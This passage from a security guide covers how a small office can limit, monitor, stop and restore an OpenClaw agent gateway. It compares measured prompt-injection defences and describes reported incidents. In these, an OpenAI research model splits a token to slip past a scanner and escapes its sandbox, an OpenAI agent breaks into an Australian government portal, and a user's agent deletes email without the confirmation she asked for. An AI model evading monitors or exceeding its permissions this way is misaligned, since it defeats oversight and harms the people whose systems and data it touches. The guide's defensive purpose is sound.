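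*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tries to keep richer summaries without giving the agent much control. When the agent reads an invoice, a trusted intermediary stores the original and returns a reference number with a short description. The agent can propose sending the invoice to a colleague, and a policy program approves or refuses that exact request. A separate executor, the only part that can send mail, checks that the request, including the recipient, has not changed since approval and that the approval has not been used before. If both checks pass, it retrieves the invoice and sends it.

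The description can still carry hostile text. It can contain up to eight fields or items at each level, with text of up to 512 characters, which is enough for a false claim. SecureClaw replaces email addresses, account numbers and web addresses in the description with placeholders. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a request can satisfy the policy and still not be what the user wanted, for example if the policy allows the right action with the wrong recipient.

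### Measured results and their costs

Deng and colleagues propose five layers of defence, from vetting add-ons before installation to restricting what the agent can execute. Their table of intended coverage only partly supports their claim that the design protects against any single point of failure, because ten of the 15 kinds of threat it lists, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, have just one layer against them. They report no success rates for the defences, though later work gives figures.

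| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt (Zeng and colleagues) | 84.1% → 57.1% | 90.4% → 64.6% |
| ResGate (Zeng and colleagues) | 84.1% → 23.6% | 90.4% → 89.3% |
| Reader and actor with form (Cheng and Tsao) | 100% → 0% | Not measured |
| SecureClaw (Ma and Schmid) | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |

The rows are not a ranking, because each test used different attacks and models. Cheng and Tsao's row shows 100% because they chose attacks that had already worked. Their result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5% even if the 649 attacks were a random sample of future ones, and real attackers will adapt. They did not measure whether the actor still handled ordinary email well, which the office would most want to know.

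The agent completed fewer harmless tasks with SecureClaw. The percentages fit 68 of 97 tasks completed without the defence and 59 with it, a loss of about one successful task in eight. With so few tasks, the true loss could be noticeably smaller or larger. DRIFT, another defence in the same comparison, cut attacks to 2.4% with a similar loss of tasks. But in a test for leaks of private data, DRIFT leaked something in 72% of cases and SecureClaw in 3%. All these runs used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so a current one might lose fewer tasks.

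*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examined 11 defences and found none that every platform fully enforced. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the agent's tools under different user accounts, which changed attack success by only a few percentage points. This is consistent with the stopped gateway case, because an agent can do a lot of harm with the tools its own account permits. SeClaw, another variant, reduced successful attacks on one model from 67.2% to 29.6%. Part of that improvement may come from incidental differences, such as clearing the session between tasks, rather than its audits of add-ons.

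### The office before and after

The table applies these limits to the office. The left column assumes the broad access described earlier, where any job can send any command to any of the four nodes.

| Job or device | Before | After | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox check | One agent reads mail, sends replies and commands all four nodes | A reader without tools labels each email; a script checks the calendar and shows a notice on the manager's phone | False alarms; urgent mail with the wrong label |
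| News summary | Web access and all node commands | Listed news sites only; the scheduler posts the result to chat | A false story on a listed site |
| Backup check | The model writes shell commands, which may delete files | A fixed script on the build server, under an account that can only read, messages the technician | The script breaks if the backup folder moves; a complete-looking backup may be unusable |
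| Heating and front door | All three jobs can send commands | No connection to this gateway; local controls and interlocks remain | Faults in the equipment; someone with physical access |

The number of job-command pairs falls from 120 to two. Both are on the manager's phone, and neither involves a shell. With the backup check running on the build server itself, the technician can also deny `system.run` for the whole gateway.

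OpenClaw's tool lists alone can't produce the first row. A list that permits the tool for nodes permits every command the nodes accept, so a model in the actor's place could also look up the phone's location. A script avoids this because its code contains only the calendar and notification commands, and the reader's labels can't add another. The office would have to write the script and connect it to the reader. That would probably take the technician an afternoon, and many households probably couldn't do it.

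The table also omits the daytime, when the manager still chats with an agent that has wider access. Anyone who takes over the gateway can undo the restrictions stored there, but the account would still be read-only and the lock would still be disconnected.

### Flexibility and ordinary scripts

One objection is that people use agents because they can't specify everything in advance. An owner who has to list every command, site and recipient has done most of the work of writing a program, and the agent can no longer handle situations she didn't foresee.

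The objection is right about some jobs. An agent that answers customers needs to look up orders, check dates and write to people it has never contacted before. Narrow limits would make it nearly useless, and the loss of one task in eight under SecureClaw suggests that even a careful design interferes with the agent's work.

But a job can interpret varied input without having broad permissions. The restricted reader needs no tools to interpret an email in any language about any subject. ResGate's small effect on legitimate tasks also suggests that a well-aimed limit need not interfere much with useful work. When a job does need broad powers, it can often stop just before the consequential step. For example, the agent can draft replies to customers overnight for the manager to send in the morning. Customers wait a few hours longer, which is acceptable for most mail.

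An ordinary script is the better choice when its author can say in advance what the inputs look like and what a correct result is. The backup check meets both conditions because it only compares a date and a file size with expected values. A model would add cost and a way for hostile text to influence the result, without improving the comparison. A script that sorted customer mail by searching for words like "urgent" would do it badly, because its author can't specify the inputs or the correct results in advance. For jobs in between, a script can do the routine part and call a model that has no tools to explain anything unusual.

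People who cannot program can have an agent write a script during the day, test it and ask someone competent to read it. *Good to Go* (2026) proposes a more automatic version, which records an agent's successful run once and then repeats the same steps without the model. It claims a 99% success rate and 99% fewer tokens. However, if the original run included a harmful call that nobody noticed, every repetition will make that call again.

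Scripts need limits too, because the rules for the agent do not cover OpenClaw's fixed commands. A mistake in one of these commands can do more damage than the same mistake in a tightly restricted agent job. The backup check is safer as a script on the build server, run under the read-only account, than as a fixed command on the gateway.

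## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

Even with its new limits, the office's backup script can break if the backup folder moves, and a hostile email can cause an urgent message to be labelled as not urgent. Nobody is present when either happens, so the exposure lasts as long as it takes someone to notice the problem and then stop it.

### Silence and success

A heartbeat that finds nothing to do sends no message, so in the chat it looks the same as one that never ran. OpenClaw's sample instructions specify this silence, which is sensible because people would soon stop reading 48 messages a day reporting that nothing has happened. But the manager also sees no message if the gateway has been off for days, or if a hostile email has led the model to classify everything as non-urgent.

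A run can also finish without errors and still do the wrong thing. As of October 2026, OpenClaw records one status for whether the job ran and another for whether the whole run finished, including delivering any required message. Neither status covers whether the result is correct, so a planted health check would count as a success under both.

Some jobs stop without any error. Archiving a conversation in OpenClaw disables every job tied to it, and restoring the conversation doesn't turn the jobs back on. The only hint beforehand is a small clock symbol next to the conversation. If the manager archives the conversation that receives the news summary while tidying up, she will probably notice within a day that the summary has stopped, but she would take much longer to notice the loss of a job that reports only problems.

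Logging, alerting and review each deal with part of this problem. A log records what happened but does not notify anyone. An alert notifies a person when a preset condition is met. In a review, a person or another program reads the records and looks for problems that no alert covers, such as a false story in a fluent news summary. If the technician reviews the records once a week, a fault that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average, or 168 heartbeats.

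### What a run record should hold

If archives disappear from the build server overnight, the technician has to find out whether the agent deleted them and what led it to do so. For a version of the backup check that still uses a model, a useful record would hold the following:

| Item | In the backup check | What it helps her find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The timer, at 02:00 | Whether someone else started the run |
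| Job version | The instruction and settings that night | Whether somebody had changed the job |
| Inputs and their sources | The log file on the build server | Which text may have misled the model |
| Tool calls | Each command with its arguments | What the agent tried to do |
| Target device | The build server | Where to look for damage |
| Result | The command output and a fresh list of the archives | Whether the model's report is true |

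The model's final message is weak evidence of the result, because the model may leave out something it did or report success after a failure.

The record also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. According to OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* (September 2026), session transcripts are ordinary files in the gateway account's home folder, and the gateway's log is in a temporary folder by default. An agent with an unrestricted shell under that account could probably change or delete both. It might do so by accident, for example when someone asks it to free disk space.

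The office could copy each record to another machine as soon as the run ends, using an account that can add records but not change or remove them. The build server is a poor place for the copies because the agent can send commands to it. An attacker who takes over the gateway can send false records from then on, but the earlier ones remain intact. The build server's operating system can keep its own log of commands, and the technician should investigate if that log doesn't match the copied records.

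These records contain customers' emails and sometimes passwords, so they are worth stealing. The office could store only an identifier for each email and rely on the mail server to keep the text, but that fails if the agent can delete mail.

### What OpenClaw keeps and reports

In October, the run history in OpenClaw's control page linked each agent run to its transcript, which should show the instruction the model received that night and its tool calls. OpenClaw kept the history for seven days, up to 2,000 runs per job. The heartbeat produces 336 runs a week, so the seven-day limit applies first, and a technician who reviews the history every Monday loses some of it by skipping a week. A job that runs every minute would reach 2,000 runs in about 33 hours. By default, OpenClaw also removed the session entries of isolated runs after 24 hours.

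OpenClaw reports errors well. When it disables a job after repeated errors, it records the reason and notifies the owner. Repeating jobs wait longer before running again after each consecutive error, from 30 seconds up to an hour. A failure at the model provider counts as an error even if the model never replied, and a run that the gateway had to abandon appears in the history as failed.

Undelivered reports are easier to miss. If a job runs normally but its message doesn't arrive, OpenClaw marks the whole run as failed but does not count it towards the errors that disable a job. The control page filters runs by whether the job ran, so a technician who filters for errors won't see these runs. Automatic disabling stops a broken job from wasting money, but if the technician overlooks the notice, the office no longer has a backup check.

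OpenClaw also has a security audit command that reports settings that have drifted from its defaults. Running it weekly would be a useful configuration check, though it would not detect a job that misbehaves within its permissions.

### Alerts that suit a schedule

The backup check is due at 02:00, and its script can signal a monitoring service when it finishes. If no signal arrives by 02:30, the service can alert the technician. The service has to run somewhere other than the gateway, or it will stop along with the jobs. It would also catch a gateway job that somebody has disabled or that the agent has judged unnecessary and removed.

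A daily check can compare the current job list with a saved copy and alert the technician to new or changed jobs. The comparison should include disabled jobs and the heartbeat's checklist, and the alert should show the old and new text side by side. An office with three jobs might change one a month, so the technician has time to read every alert. Newly paired nodes are just as rare, and alerts for them are particularly useful because some pairing routes need no human approval.

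For jobs that do the same thing every night, a good alert is one that triggers the first time a job uses a new command or destination. A planted health check would trigger it on its first run by contacting an unfamiliar address. A job that searches the web visits new sites all the time, so its alert should cover only the places where it sends information. The technician should write the initial list of normal destinations herself. If the monitor builds the list from the first week of runs, the list will include any address that an attacker's planted command contacted that week.

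Each job needs its own cost baseline. An alert at three times normal use would have caught every malicious version of the headline skill that Dong and colleagues tested, including those that returned the correct headline.

The technician's own phone, which the office has never paired with the gateway, is a better place to send alerts than the manager's phone, where the agent may be able to dismiss them. The alerts should not pass through the gateway, because an attacker who controls it can suppress them.

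### False alarms at 48 runs a day

Suppose a monitor checks every heartbeat and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of harmless ones. With 48 heartbeats a day, that gives

48 × 0.01 = 0.48 false alarms a day,

or about one every two days. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the technician spends about two and a half hours a month on them. The time is bearable, but if the office has one real problem every six months, she will see nearly 90 false alarms for each real one. After that many, she may close the next alarm without reading it properly, as Anthropic's paid testers seem to have done with approval prompts.

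The alarms will probably come in clusters. A strange but harmless newsletter that triggers the monitor at 09:00 may trigger it again at 09:30 and at every heartbeat after that. Combining alarms with the same cause into one message reduces interruptions without hiding anything.

The technician could also ask for an alarm only when two heartbeats in a row look suspicious. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to

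48 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0048 a day,

or about one every seven months. The newsletter would still cause an alarm, because its errors are not independent. The rule also delays every real warning by half an hour and misses an attack that needs only one run. It suits a gradual rise in cost, but a message to an unknown address should raise an alarm the first time.

An alarm at night is useful only if someone responds or the monitor acts automatically. Pausing the inbox check until morning disrupts the office very little, even if the alarm is false. Waking the technician makes sense when a pause would not be enough, for example if someone has started to download the backups.

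### Watching a sequence of actions

Alerts that check actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from several actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a research model that could work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an access token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran, so the scanner never found the complete token.

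In another test, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish its results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

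OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It published no detection or false-alarm rates, and it already knew about the situations it tested. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it did any damage. Rating that as minor seems generous, since a similar command on the office's gateway could stop all of the office's monitoring.

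Agents can also behave this way during ordinary work. According to TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'*, the security laboratory Irregular reported in March 2026 that agents doing routine office tasks in a simulated company sometimes bypassed the company's security controls without being told to.

A monitor for office jobs should receive the job's purpose and a record of the full run. Looking up a customer, reading an invoice and sending an email are each normal actions, but together they may be a leak if the job was only supposed to label incoming mail. Because the full record includes any hostile text in the run, the monitor needs the same protection from prompt injection as other reviewing models.

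### An intrusion found after 54 days

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into non-public parts of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI had not authorized this and found no evidence that anyone's medical records were involved.

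Most of the dates below come from documents that the Australian government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarizes.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
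| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI had logged the incident, but no alert or timely review followed. It found the incident only because its agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face, in July prompted it to review earlier runs. Services Australia hadn't noticed either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems missed the access. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

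OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the access and alerted staff to review it urgently. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a test of it. OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The warning was delayed further because OpenAI emailed it to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for about 35 hours. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to know more, and that it now thought it better to tell those affected early, even with incomplete facts. The risk is that an early warning can mislead. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later stated that the model had retrieved credentials. The sender of an early warning should therefore make clear what is still unknown and correct the warning as it learns more.

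Neither of these OpenAI cases involved a household scheduler. The agents were experimental models in internal use, training or evaluation, and the Medicare agent ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also has far more data to search than the technician does. By October, it was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes, according to Information Age. The technician could probably search the office's records in an afternoon if they still existed. But OpenClaw keeps its run history for seven days, so if she discovered an incident after 54 days, its record would have been gone for 47 days.

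### Stopping an agent from a distance

Noticing a problem at once doesn't help much if the owner can't stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, posted that her OpenClaw agent was deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes a screenshot in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the computer.

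The evidence is Yue's own posts and screenshots, which news outlets repeated. Her account is credible, since she gained nothing from an embarrassing story about her own field, but no one has confirmed the details against an independent log. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost and that the agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox.

Yue thought the size of her main inbox was the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the inbox's size triggered compaction, in which the program summarizes a long session to make room. The summary may have left out her instruction to wait. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but was not sure she had found them all. The agent apologized and promised not to do it again, but the promise was only more text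 in the session, so it was no more reliable than the instruction the agent had just broken.

The damage stayed limited partly because Yue was watching the run and was close enough to run to the computer. At 02:00 the office's technician is at home, so she needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on it reading a message, such as a separate remote login to the gateway machine. She could also cancel the model provider's access key on the provider's website, which would stop the gateway from calling that model, although fixed commands would continue and a backup model from another provider might take over. For a runaway inbox job, withdrawing the agent's access at the mail provider may be quickest. She should try each method during the day, before she needs it.

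### The order of an emergency stop

When the technician suspects a compromise, she should first stop further damage and then find out what happened:

1. Halt the schedules and all active runs. If she ends only the current run, the timer can start another.
2. Disconnect the nodes. A program that the agent started on the build server may continue after the gateway stops, and the node could accept new commands when the gateway comes back. The heating and the door should go to their local safe states.
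3. Revoke the credentials at the services that issued them, using a computer the agent has never controlled. Someone who has copied the mail token no longer needs the gateway.
4. Preserve the records, including the job database, logs, transcripts and memory files, before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
5. Inspect the jobs and the memory. A planted job or a false note could otherwise restart the problem after the repair.
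6. Restore one capability at a time, so that if the trouble returns, she knows which one brought it back.

Revoking credentials is more urgent than copying records, because an attacker with a working token can go on reading mail, while the records on a stopped gateway will mostly stay as they are. Two people could do both at once. If an agent has obviously just misread an instruction, replacing every credential may be unnecessary, but as the deleted archives showed, a mistake and an attack can look the same at first.

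OpenClaw's own emergency guide also begins with stopping the gateway, which halts its schedules and cuts off commands to the nodes. The owner then closes outside network access, restricts who can message the agent and replaces the credentials before reviewing the logs, transcripts and recent settings changes. The September version had no separate step for disconnecting the nodes or for inspecting scheduled jobs and memory files, so an owner who followed only this guide could replace every credential and still leave a planted job in place.

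While the gateway is running, OpenClaw keeps deleting old run history on its usual timetable, even if the schedules are turned off. OpenClaw's log is in the temporary folder by default, and many Linux systems empty that folder at restart, so the technician should copy the log before she reboots the machine.

She should check disabled jobs, the heartbeat checklist, installed skills and the list of paired devices. She also needs to check the operating system's own scheduler, where Zenity Labs placed its foothold. The simplest way to repair the memory files is to restore a copy from before the incident, but she needs the records to work out when it began.

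### Bringing the agent back

Restarting the gateway can itself cause harm, because missed jobs may run late and a payment that the emergency stop interrupted may run again. The technician can prevent this by starting the gateway with `cron.enabled` set to `false`, which keeps all scheduled jobs off while she checks them.

She might then restore ordinary chat without tools, followed by the restricted email reader and the notices on the manager's phone. Each should run for at least one full cycle before she adds the next. A working day is probably enough for the inbox check, but a weekly job needs at least a week. The tests should also use a realistic amount of data. Yue saw no problem when testing on a small inbox, perhaps because it never triggered compaction. A better test would use a full copy of the office's mailbox and a token that can't delete anything from the original.

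If a particular email caused the trouble, the technician can replay it on a test agent with dummy tools to see whether the repair works. One clean replay is weak evidence, because the model may behave differently each time. OpenAI notes this limitation in its own replays. Suppose the email originally caused the trouble on 30% of attempts and the repair has changed nothing. The chance that three independent replays all pass is 0.7³, or about 34%. With ten replays it falls to about 3%, so she should run at least ten before reconnecting the real mailbox.
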